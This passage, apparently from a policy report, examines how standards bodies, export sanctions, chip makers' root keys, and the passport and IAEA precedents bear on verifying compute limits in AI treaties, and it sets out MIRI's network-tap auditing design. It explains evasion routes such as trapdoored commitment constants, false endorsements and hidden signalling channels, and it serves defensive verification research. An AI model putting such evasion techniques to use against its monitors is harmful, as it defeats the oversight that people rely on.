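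Anyone who disagrees with a decision can appeal within two months. The complaint goes first to the working group's chairs and then, if necessary, to the area director, the full IESG and the Internet Architecture Board. The trustees of the Internet Society, the US nonprofit that supports the IETF, consider only complaints that the rules themselves are inadequate. This procedure is much clearer than the other two bodies', but a state could use it only through an individual expert, and no outside arbitrator would hear the case.

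The IETF's April 2026 list of RATS drafts suggests that a few people do most of the writing. It names 29 authors for 13 working group drafts. Henk Birkholz of the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology in Germany is an author of 11, and Thomas Fossati of Linaro is an author of seven. Ned Smith, who chairs the group with Kathleen Moriarty, and Wei Pan are each authors of four. RFC 9334, published in 2023, listed Smith at Intel, Pan at Huawei, and its other three authors at Fraunhofer, Microsoft and a small Canadian company. Moriarty, a former security area director who has worked for Dell, is an author of one draft.

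No single company or country dominates this list. Between them, the chairs wrote or co-wrote five of the 13 drafts, which gives them a conflict of interest when they judge consensus on those documents. Working groups usually leave that decision to the other chair. Delay is a more likely problem for a regime, because the formats would probably advance much more slowly if two or three of these people changed jobs.

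The IETF never alters an RFC after publication and can only issue another that updates or replaces it. An agreement that cited RFC 9711, the standard for attestation tokens, would therefore continue to refer to the same text whatever the working group did later. The token format also has identifiers for private use, so the parties to the agreement could add a metering claim without the IETF's permission.

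### ZKProof's teams and NIST's role

ZKProof has divided its work among five teams since May 2023. The Standards team oversees specifications and decides when to call one a standard, while the Editors maintain the Community Reference. The Events team organises workshops, and the Executive team manages funding and administration. The Steering team assesses the whole organisation's progress.

According to ZKProof, each of its teams elects its own chair by majority and can revise its own core membership. This includes the Steering team, so its members choose who joins them, and the wider community has no vote. One or two steering members observe each of the other teams, and the Executive team must include at least three steering members and someone from every other team. These links help the teams coordinate, but they also let the same people sit on several teams. A small group that agreed could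 therefore settle most questions, and ZKProof has published no procedure for appealing its decisions.

ZKProof lists 37 partners on its website. More than half are blockchain companies or foundations, such as the Ethereum Foundation, the Zcash Foundation and Matter Labs. Google, Microsoft, the bank ING and the accounting firm Deloitte also appear, but no government does. The list is an imperfect guide to current support, since it still includes Novi, Facebook's digital payments business, which closed in 2022. The main risk for a regime is probably mismatched priorities, since blockchain companies mostly want short proofs that take little computation to check, while an AI agreement would need proofs about enormous numerical calculations.

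States other than the United States may also question NIST's involvement, because it is an agency of the US Department of Commerce, which enforces US export controls. NIST collaborated with ZKProof until 2024, and during that time gave some talks jointly with other ZKProof editors. In November 2023 it presented its views on standardising advanced cryptography at a ZKProof policy event in Washington. NIST had no formal veto over ZKProof's work, and its influence now comes mainly through its own call for threshold schemes and proofs.

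Other states have a historical reason for caution. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. The following year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen the generator's constants could know a secret that made its output predictable. In 2013 press reports based on documents from Edward Snowden linked the weakness to the US National Security Agency, and NIST later withdrew the generator. But states wary of NIST still use the AES cipher, which two Belgian cryptographers designed and NIST selected in an open competition. Experts from any country can assess a design if its designers explain where every constant came from.

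This matters for zero-knowledge proofs because a Pedersen commitment also depends on public constants. Take the small group from the earlier Schnorr example, multiplication modulo 23 with generator 2. A commitment to *m* with the random number *r* is 2ᵐ × 8ʳ. Suppose a declaring party has used 7 units of computation and picks *r* = 2. Its commitment is 2⁷ × 8², which reduces to 13 × 18 = 234, or 4 modulo 23. If the party knows that 8 is 2³, it can calculate that *m* = 1 and *r* = 4 give the same commitment, since 2¹ × 8⁴ is also 4 modulo 23. It can then claim to have used only one unit, and the claim will match the commitment.

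In a group of the size used in practice, nobody can feasibly find the relation between two constants unless they chose the constants to have a relation they knew. A state that chose constants this way, kept the relation secret and put the constants into a standard could deceive every proof verifier that used them, even if the software were entirely correct. The usual protection is to derive the second constant from a hash of a public phrase, so that all parties can repeat the derivation.

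### Copyright and patents

The IETF Trust's terms allow anyone to copy, distribute and translate an RFC, and to modify its code under a permissive licence, but they do not generally allow others to publish a modified version of the text. Rival states could therefore write a profile that cites RFC 9711 and adds rules to it, but they generally could not publish an edited RFC as their own standard. ZKProof's Creative Commons licence has no such restriction. The two proof drafts that moved from ZKProof to the IRTF now come under the stricter IETF Trust terms.

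Copyright licences give no permission to use an invention that somebody has patented, and the three bodies treat patents differently.

| Body | Duty to disclose patents | Licence terms |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | Participants must disclose patents they know of if they or their employer own them and the patents cover a contribution they make or discuss | None required, so the owner may charge royalties or refuse a licence |
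| ZKProof | Patent holders must disclose relevant patents before contributing to the Community Reference or a proposal | Should be reasonable and non-discriminatory, and preferably allow free open-source implementations |
| Confidential Computing Consortium | None in the charter | Depend on each project's licence |

ZKProof's *Charter, IP Policy, and Code of Conduct* states what patent holders "should" offer but does not bind anyone to a particular licence, though its terms sound more generous than the IETF's. Veraison's licence, Apache 2.0, is firmer because every contributor grants users a free licence to any of its patents that its contribution would otherwise infringe. A user who sues over patents in the same software loses this patent licence. Some other consortium projects have simpler licences that do not mention patents.

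None of these arrangements binds a patent holder who never took part. Patents can slow adoption. Schnorr patented his signature scheme, and for years many developers used alternatives, partly to avoid the patent, which expired in 2008. However, patents would probably add to the cost of a verification regime without blocking it. Most governments can authorise the use of a patented invention for public purposes if they compensate the owner, and neither side in a security agreement is likely to let a royalty dispute stop an inspection.

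### US export rules and Chinese participants

The United States added Huawei to its Entity List in May 2019. US companies then needed a licence to give Huawei most US technology, and many were unsure whether a technical discussion at a standards meeting counted. IEEE, an engineering society that also publishes standards, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals, but lifted the restriction within days, after the Department of Commerce clarified the rules. Huawei was still able to join the Confidential Computing Consortium in October 2019 as a founding Premier member, which gave it a vote there.

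The uncertainty also hurt US influence, because some US companies told their engineers to avoid discussions that included Huawei. In June 2020 the Department of Commerce allowed companies to share certain less sensitive technology with Huawei for standards work without a licence. It extended this permission in 2022 to other listed organisations and to some software and encryption technology, and revised the rules again in 2024. The IETF was less exposed from the beginning, because US export rules do not cover published information and the IETF works through public drafts, mailing lists and meetings.

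In this case open standards work survived a serious dispute between the two states most likely to need an AI agreement. Huawei's engineer remained an author of RATS drafts, and its representatives were still on the consortium's board and technical council seven years after the listing. But the United States wrote the exemption and could withdraw it, and China could order its own companies to leave. The exemption also covers only work towards a published standard, not confidential product design. A Chinese expert who wanted to inspect the closed firmware of an advanced US accelerator could still need a US licence, even if both governments had accepted the attestation format that reports the firmware's hash.

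### The removal of Russian Linux maintainers

Sanctions can have a more severe effect. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, deleted about a dozen entries from the file that lists the maintainers of each part of the kernel. Most of the deleted maintainers had Russian email addresses. He attributed the change to "various compliance requirements" and wrote that maintainers could return if they supplied sufficient documentation. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the decision.

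The project gave no detailed explanation at first. James Bottomley, another senior developer, later wrote that lawyers had advised the project to restrict collaboration with people who worked for companies under US sanctions, or for companies owned or controlled by sanctioned ones. The maintainers lost their recognised role without prior public discussion. They kept the right to copy, change and distribute the kernel under its open-source licence, and their code remained in it.

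This precedent matters for attestation software because the Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel, also contains the Confidential Computing Consortium. Huawei's position differs from that of the Russian companies because the Entity List restricts the supply of technology to it, while blocking sanctions prohibit almost all dealings. If the United States imposed blocking sanctions on Huawei, the Linux Foundation could hardly keep accepting its fees or giving it a board seat. The charter's promise not to exclude members unreasonably would offer little protection, since the foundation must obey US law. The companies that administer the IETF's meetings and funds are also in the United States.

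A sanctioned party to a verification regime could keep the code and build its own version, but it might lose its say over future updates and its early access to reports of security flaws. Its engineers would then have to find and fix some of those flaws themselves, while the other side's engineers would still get help from the original project.

### The manufacturers' root keys

Whoever holds a root key can vouch for any chip. The key's value depends on secrecy, so a state that rejects the holder's decisions cannot make its own copy.

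In AMD's SEV-SNP, for example, AMD's root key signs the certificate of an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for each chip. The chip signs its evidence with its own key, and an attestation verifier follows the certificates back to AMD. Because the chip's key changes with its firmware version, the verifier needs a new certificate after a security update. With a similar design, the cluster of 8,192 accelerators in the earlier example would need 8,192 new certificates from the manufacturer after every such update.

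NVIDIA gives each of its data-centre GPUs a unique key during manufacture and certifies that key. It also runs services that attestation verifiers use to check which certificates it has revoked and what measurements approved firmware should produce. An inspectorate with its own verifier would still depend on these services.

Manufacturers need these powers for ordinary security. If an attacker extracts a chip's key, the manufacturer has to revoke that chip's certificate. Services also end for commercial reasons. In April 2025 Intel shut down the older of its two attestation services for SGX, and customers had to move to the newer one. Commercial customers can plan for such a change, but amending a treaty might take longer than the time Intel's customers had to switch.

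The threat to a regime depends on where the manufacturer is based. Suppose a Chinese developer declares a cluster of US chips. The US government could order the manufacturer to revoke their certificates or stop issuing new ones, and the developer's honest reports would then fail verification. Under the example policy, each rejected report adds about 5.2 × 10¹⁹ operations to the total. If the whole cluster failed for four days, it would add

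8,192 × 4 × 5.2 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴

operations. The declared run of 8.4 × 10²⁴ would rise to about 1.01 × 10²⁵ and break the limit of 10²⁵, although the developer had done nothing wrong. Three days would not be enough.

The opposite risk arises when a developer's chips come from a manufacturer in its own country, because the government could order that manufacturer to endorse chips with a hidden way to undercount operations. China would have this concern about NVIDIA chips in a US data centre, and the United States would have it about Huawei chips in a Chinese one. Both governments can legally require companies to assist with intelligence work, so a manufacturer's good intentions would not remove the risk.

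False endorsements are harder to detect than wrongful revocations because a false endorsement looks exactly like a true one. The developer affected by a wrongful revocation would notice it at once and could dispute it, and the parties could agree to ignore revocations that came without technical evidence. A register of the chips' keys would stop the manufacturer from adding fictitious chips later, but it would not reveal a flaw built into the chips beforehand.

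Manufacturers have reasons to resist such orders. A company known to have issued false endorsements would lose customers who use attestation to protect their own data, and many employees might have to keep the secret. These reasons matter somewhat for a company with worldwide sales, but less for one that sells mainly to its own government and domestic companies, or if officials could obtain the key without telling most of the company.

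None of the three bodies governs these decisions. The RATS working group's charter describes an attestation verifier with "trusted links to the supply chain". The group standardises how to express an endorsement, but it does not decide who deserves that trust or when a manufacturer may withdraw an endorsement. Several of the manufacturers sit on the consortium's board, but its charter gives the board no authority over the manufacturers' keys.

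Website certificates have a stronger check, because browser developers decide which certificate companies to trust and can remove a company that breaks their conditions. In 2011 intruders used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company, to issue false certificates. The main browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt within weeks. Its customers could buy certificates from another company. An inspectorate could likewise reject a chip manufacturer's root key, but the owner of 8,192 installed accelerators could not get replacement endorsements elsewhere, because only the original manufacturer can vouch for the keys inside those chips.

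## Ways for a regime to adopt, adapt or avoid the standards

A regime can cite a standard as it stands, write a profile of it, maintain a separate copy, or build something new. The choice determines how much the regime depends on the standards bodies, who can change the rules, and who fixes them when someone finds a flaw.

### Four routes

| Route | Who handles updates and urgent fixes | Main cost | Failure it invites |
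|---|---|---|---|
| Cite the standard as it stands | The standards body, on its own timetable | Very little | Compliant products that cannot work together, or a duty to use a text with a known flaw |
| Write a profile | The standards body for the base text, the regime for its own rules | A small drafting and testing staff | Local rules that ordinary software does not support |
| Freeze and maintain a separate copy | The regime's own engineers | A permanent maintenance team | Flaws that the original project has already fixed |
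| Build anew | The regime's own engineers | Design, review, testing and perhaps new hardware | Mistakes that few outsiders have looked for |

An agreement that cites a standard can name a fixed version or the latest one. With a fixed version, the parties know exactly what they accepted, but they may have to amend the agreement to stop using something unsafe. An agreement from 2004 that required SHA-1, then a common hash function, would have needed an amendment by 2017, when researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. If the agreement names the latest version, a standards body can change the parties' obligations without their consent. One compromise is to put technical references in an annex with a faster amendment procedure. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change that the Executive Council recommends is approved if no state objects within 90 days,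 which is quick for a treaty but slow for responding to a security flaw.

If the regime's profile permits two signature algorithms and somebody breaks one, the regime can withdraw the broken one the same day without waiting for the IETF. A flaw in the base standard would still need a repair from the IETF, or a temporary rule that works around it.

Freezing makes most sense for code, where it can protect the regime from new mistakes. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts a large share of internet connections, was disclosed in April 2014. It first appeared in version 1.0.1, so anyone still using the 0.9.8 series was safe from it. But in June the developers fixed another serious flaw that 0.9.8 did contain. The maintainers of a frozen copy have to follow the original project closely, because attackers can use each public fix to find the same flaw in the copy. If both states must approve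 every release, the copy will remain exposed while they deliberate. They could suspend attestation in the meantime, but a policy that counts missing reports as full-speed work would then need an exemption.

Building from scratch gives the parties the most control but leaves them with all the work. Programmers repeated known Fiat–Shamir errors for years, even in software that guarded large sums of money. A format used only by two governments would attract far fewer reviewers.

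The parties to an agreement can combine these routes. They might cite existing hash and signature standards, profile the IETF's EAT and EAR formats, keep their own copy of Veraison and write the metering program from scratch.

### Electronic passports

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, chose a profile for electronic passports. Its Doc 9303 lets a border officer in one country check a passport from another. The passport's chip communicates by radio under ISO/IEC 14443, and its signed data uses the IETF's Cryptographic Message Syntax. For the signing keys, ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2015) relies on X.509, a certificate format that ISO/IEC and the International Telecommunication Union publish, and on RFC 5280, the IETF's rules for using X.509 on the internet.

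Those base standards allow long chains of certificates and many optional features. ICAO narrowed them to one signing authority for each state, which certifies the other keys directly. Every state controls the facilities that generate its own keys. The system works as follows:

1. The state's signing authority creates a key pair and sends the public key to other states, for example by diplomatic courier. Each receiving state decides whether to trust it.
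2. The authority certifies a separate key for signing passports. ICAO recommends using this key for no more than three months.
3. The passport office signs the holder's data and stores the signature and the certificate on the chip.
4. At the border, software follows the signature back to the issuing state's public key and checks that the state has not revoked the certificate.

Old keys have to remain usable for a long time. If a state replaces its main key every three years and its passports last for ten, each public key must be valid for a little over 13 years. A border system may therefore hold five keys for that state at once. An inspectorate that wanted to recheck old training records would similarly have to keep old keys.

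ICAO also requires a state to give 90 days' notice before it replaces its main key and to distribute revocation information within 48 hours of revoking a certificate. A failed signature does not by itself invalidate a passport, because the officer can still examine the document in other ways. This is a useful precedent for AI, where an expired certificate could cause accurate evidence from a chip to fail verification. Before presuming a violation, a regime might give the developer a few days to show by other means what the chip was doing.

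The profile has needed regular maintenance. ICAO (2011) lists 11 releases of a supplement to Doc 9303 by November of that year. ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2021), the current edition of the part on keys, is 100 pages long and was amended in June 2024. The 2015 edition still required border systems to accept certificates issued under the previous profile as well as the new one.

Some of ICAO's rules conflict with the standards they build on. ICAO lets a state's signing authority change its name, which is incompatible with part of RFC 5280's procedure for checking revocations. The 2015 edition of the rules also required states to write out elliptic-curve parameters in full, while the IETF's RFC 5480 forbids this in internet certificates and requires the name of a standard curve. The difference can affect security. In January 2020 Microsoft fixed a Windows flaw that let attackers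 forge certificates by supplying their own curve parameters. An AI profile that departed from EAT or CoRIM would similarly require changes to ordinary software, and reviewers would have to examine each change.

### The passport key directory

Exchanging keys between each pair of states becomes cumbersome as the number of states grows, since 110 states form 5,995 pairs. ICAO therefore runs a Public Key Directory, to which participants upload certificates and revocation lists. The directory checks each item's signature and format before publishing it. Anyone may read the contents, including states that do not participate.

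The ICAO Council created the Public Key Directory in 2007, and it operates under a memorandum of understanding (ICAO, *PKD Governance*). Participants nominate the 15 members of its board, and the Council appoints them. The board approves amendments to the directory's technical documents (ICAO, *Publications*). The directory had 110 participants in June 2026 (ICAO, 2026). They include the United States, China, India and Ukraine (ICAO, 2025), so political rivals can evidently share such a service.

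It is also cheap. Under ICAO's *PKD Fee Schedule 2026* (2026), a new participant pays a one-time fee of $15,900. The 107 participants also split ICAO's own annual cost of $771,400, about $7,200 each, and pay a further fee for the company that operates the system. The operator can change. Bundesdruckerei's *Ten years of safe travel worldwide* (2026) announced in April 2026 that the German group had handed over operation to Netrust after ten years.

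Each state decides which keys to accept, and publication in the directory does not make a key trustworthy. A state may publish a signed list of the foreign keys it trusts, but other states that use the list have to apply their own policies to it.

A similar directory for AI could hold chip keys, revocations and reference values, and CoSERV could supply the query format. The parties would probably want to restrict access, because a complete list of chip keys would reveal how many accelerators each state had declared. The directory could also keep copies of the manufacturers' certificates, so an inspectorate could still check older evidence if a manufacturer closed its service.

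### Where the passport parallel fails

A state that issues passports usually wants other states to accept them, and its citizens suffer if they do not. It is not under inspection by a rival. Its signature shows that it issued the passport, but the information inside may be false. British authorities concluded that the two suspects in the 2018 Salisbury poisoning had travelled on genuine Russian passports, probably under false names. Checking the signatures at the border would not have revealed any false names.

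If states held the signing keys for their own AI chips, as they do for their passports, a declaring party could sign any operation count it chose. A border officer can compare the traveller's face with the passport photograph, but an inspectorate has no equally simple way to compare a signed count with the work a chip performed.

State-held keys would still suit statements that a state is responsible for, such as its approval of the metering program or its declaration of a data centre. But the declaring party must not be able to use the key that signs the meter's readings. Today that key is usually inside the chip, which makes the regime depend again on the manufacturers' root keys.

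### Shared equipment at the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long dealt with hosts that might try to deceive it. Automated nuclear plants need expensive built-in instruments, which the agency sometimes shares with the plant's operator or the national authorities. Sharing can save money and reduce inspectors' exposure to radiation, but the operator could alter the equipment or use its data to plan a deception.

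*Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) describes the agency's assumed adversary, who knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys. The adversary can get a copy to practise on, make exact counterfeits of damaged enclosures and touch every cable outside the enclosures. Commercial TEE manufacturers exclude much of this from their threat models, but a declaring party could do all of it in its own data centre.

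The IAEA's precautions cover the whole life of an instrument:

1. The agency takes part in the design from an early stage. Adding authentication later is expensive and may be impossible.
2. Specialists analyse the vulnerabilities of the particular sharing arrangement, in addition to the review that every instrument receives.
3. Enclosures that show signs of opening protect the sensors and data cables. They carry IAEA seals or common seals, and the other party cannot open them unless the agency is present.
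4. The equipment authenticates its data cryptographically before the adversary has an opportunity to change them.
5. The IAEA approves and installs every upgrade and software patch.

The agency also controls when the operator sees the data. Suppose a container holds 100 kg of material, but ordinary measurement error makes the instrument read 99.2 kg. An operator who saw the reading before declaring could remove 0.8 kg and declare 99.2 kg. Tolk and Zendel therefore advise against sharing a measurement until the operator has made its declaration. An AI inspectorate that estimated computation from power use should follow the same rule, since a developer who knew the estimate could adjust its declared total to match.

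Sealed equipment would be hard to manage in a large training cluster. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them due to hardware. At the same rate per GPU, the cluster of 8,192 accelerators would have about four interruptions a day. If technicians could open a server only with an inspector present, the regime would need inspectors on site or a supply of registered spare machines. It would also have to install urgent firmware fixes across the whole cluster itself.

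The IAEA's method mainly protects the inspecting side. For nuclear warheads, whose owners have secrets to protect, researchers built a system called CIVET. It analyses radiation readings with jointly developed software on simple hardware and shows inspectors only whether the object passed. Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that three decades of research into mutually trusted electronics for nuclear treaties have produced nothing more complex than extremely minimal chips. AI accelerators, which have billions of transistors, are far more complex.

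### Confidential computing as one layer

Proposals for AI verification differ on whether to rely on the security features of commercial chips despite this record. Harack and colleagues propose two ways to commit to a developer's work. One relies on these features, using confidential computing on the AI chips to produce the commitments. The other uses new hardware on the network to commit to all the traffic. In both cases a neutral data centre later receives the plaintext, checks it against the commitments and runs the agreed tests.

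Some leading chips already support confidential computing, while the network hardware needs more research. Harack and colleagues think, however, that equipment outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work. They suggest running both systems in parallel, because the security of the two systems would depend on different roots of trust. Even confidential computing would require mutual inspection and continuous monitoring of the hardware, so the inspectorate would not rely on a manufacturer's signature alone.

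*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use external devices, one with network taps and the other with sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed.

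Baker and colleagues think that on-chip features might eventually leave the smallest margin of error. These features still have unsolved technical problems and depend on suppliers that the parties may not trust, and insecure chips might have to be replaced. Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop thoroughly vetted open-source designs for secure start-up, confidential computing and tamper protection, and chip manufacturers to adopt them. This would make the lower levels of an attestation system much easier to inspect, but Harack and colleagues estimate that chips with new mechanisms would take several years to become a meaningful share of all AI hardware.

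Several layers, like two attestation verifiers, help only if their errors are unrelated. A regime could standardise the hash function across layers but should require each layer's code to be written separately.

### The MIRI design

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, has published differing views on secure hardware. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart of MIRI saw a role for TEEs in evaluating models without exposing them, but doubted that existing chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Cankaya, also at MIRI, now recommends that researchers largely stop trying to make AI chips that two rival states can both trust. He points out that an attacker can sabotage a chip by changing its dopants, the impurities that control how it conducts electricity. This adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to detect, even with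 an electron microscope.

His design instead records what enters and leaves a group of AI servers and later repeats a random sample of the work. It has never been built as a complete system, and Cankaya presents it as a working draft. One request to an AI model would pass through it as follows:

1. The request enters the servers over a monitored network link, and the answer leaves over the same link. A network tap copies all the traffic.
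2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets. It does not interpret the contents.
3. The hashes leave the data centre through a gateway that removes hidden signals in the light or its timing. Glass fibre splitters give both sides the same output.
4. The developer repeats the hashing on its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. It keeps the traffic, or a means of reproducing it, and writes a manifest that states what each group of hashes represents.
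5. Later, the inspectorate chooses some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to an isolated auditing room inside the developer's data centre.
6. The developer supplies the original traffic and the information needed to repeat the computation.
7. Separate computers, at least one each for the developer, the inspectorate and a third party, check the traffic against the hashes and repeat the computation. They then test whether the work followed the rules.
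8. The computers compare their verdicts. A result leaves the room only if they agree, and both sides receive it.

Each side therefore needs to trust only its own computer. The equipment that both sides must inspect consists of simple optical parts, such as a splitter made by fusing two glass fibres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap on similar principles, in which processors that are not mutually trusted check the same hashes.

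Repeating a large model's computation still needs fast hardware. Cankaya proposes running it on an untrusted AI accelerator that has no access to the developer's claimed answer. A small trusted device would then compare the two results. Without the claimed answer, a sabotaged accelerator could hardly fake a match.

If 1% of the recorded work broke the rules, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one example, however large the data centre. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the auditing room, and Cankaya keeps them as a "tentative plan B". One existing system would take about 67 GPU-hours to prove 300 passes of a 13-billion-parameter model, each over 2,048 tokens. That amount of computing is manageable, but the mismatch between the proofs and the accelerators' rounded arithmetic remains unsolved.

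A failed check could have an innocent cause. A developer fails the challenge if it cannot produce the original traffic. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the developer may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the parties investigate. They also investigate if the auditing computers disagree. The inspectorate's computer could be programmed to disagree, because each failure to release a result would leak one bit of information, so the parties must limit how many failures they tolerate.

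The design suits running finished models better than training new ones. A few hundred accelerators can serve users as a self-contained group, with modest traffic crossing the tap. For a training run, the monitored group might have to include the entire cluster, or the taps would have to sample the much faster links between servers. Cankaya lists this as an open engineering question. Guards and sensors would also have to stop the developer from sending data around the taps.

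Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on the system costing less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. If the 8,192 accelerators cost $30,000 each, those limits would be about $25 million and $2.5 million. The percentages are targets, and he gives no total cost for a complete system.

The three proposals also assume different rules. Cankaya wants evidence of each computation because he thinks the total number of operations reveals too little about covert development or prohibited uses. Parties to an agreement that only capped training might reasonably accept a less detailed record.

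### Shared formats in the MIRI design

A regime that avoids mutually trusted chips needs no manufacturer's root key, but the two sides' equipment must still produce and read the same data.

| Item | Existing material | What the parties would have to define |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic hashes | SHA-2 and SHA-3 | How many packets go into each hash, and in what order |
| Tap signatures | COSE, the IETF's format for signing CBOR data, and X.509 certificates | Which taps may sign, and how to register and replace their keys |
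| Manifest | CBOR or JSON | All of its fields |
| Information for repeating the work | No common specification | Fields for the chip model, weights, software, division of work between chips and batch size |
| Verdict | EAR | A short, fixed form |

Cankaya acknowledges that the parties would need a fixed scheme for hashing and signing. If the tap put 64 packets into each hash and the developer's software put in 65, none of their hashes would match, even though both had recorded the traffic correctly.

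EAR would need particular care because its tokens include the time of issue and the identity of the appraisal software. Three auditing computers running different software would produce three different tokens for the same verdict, and the comparison would fail. A malicious computer could also hide information in its choice of which optional fields to include, with ten such fields carrying ten bits. A suitable profile would fix every field, take the time from the inspectorate's challenge and use an encoding that allows only one way to write each message. The computers would compare this message before anyone signed it.

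"Building anew" therefore applies more to the hardware and the procedure than to the data formats. The parties could cite existing standards for hashes and signatures, profile an existing standard for the verdict, and write the manifest format themselves.

### Requests to the standards bodies

Commitments, records of the work and verdicts appear in all three designs, so the parties could begin to standardise them before they decide which hardware to trust. No regime exists to request these standards, but anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so a university or a national AI institute could start.

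A regime could most usefully ask the RATS working group for an EAT profile for AI training, built around a metering claim like the earlier example. A companion profile of EAR could report the total and any missing evidence. The existing drafts on accelerators, AI agents and finished models are a start, but none of them covers counting training operations. The process could be slow, since the group began work in 2019 and published EAT in 2025. A profile should take less time because the base standard is finished, and engineers could test it with private identifiers before it is published.

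*AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a similar but broader effort. It notes a lack of common attestation standards across TEEs such as AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100, and suggests unified formats, tools for auditors and reference implementations for managing AI systems' keys. The EAT specification already meets part of this need, but it still lacks agreement on what each kind of chip should put into a token and software that can read the result.

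The Confidential Computing Consortium could help with that software. A regime might ask it for a GPU plugin for Veraison, with sample evidence that engineers in every state could test. The consortium's planned guidance on confidential AI training mainly needs people to write it, so paying two or three engineers to do that would probably achieve more than a formal request.

A sensible first request to ZKProof is a small proof statement showing that the sum of several committed totals is below a public limit. The Sigma draft already contains most of the necessary mathematics, so the remaining work would mainly be specifying the encoding and writing test vectors, including false totals that a proof verifier must reject. A second, much harder request would cover the arithmetic of one training step. No current ZKProof working group covers either request, so a team would have to propose a new group.

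No standards body is an obvious fit for the manifest. The IETF's SCITT group has worked on tamper-evident logs of signed statements about software, which could provide the outer structure, but the descriptions of AI work would be new. Harack and colleagues urge states to support interoperable verification standards and suggest that any institution could start an open project to develop the infrastructure. Such a project would attract contributors more easily if the result also had a commercial use. For example, a company that rents out accelerators could give customers a signed count of operations with each bill.
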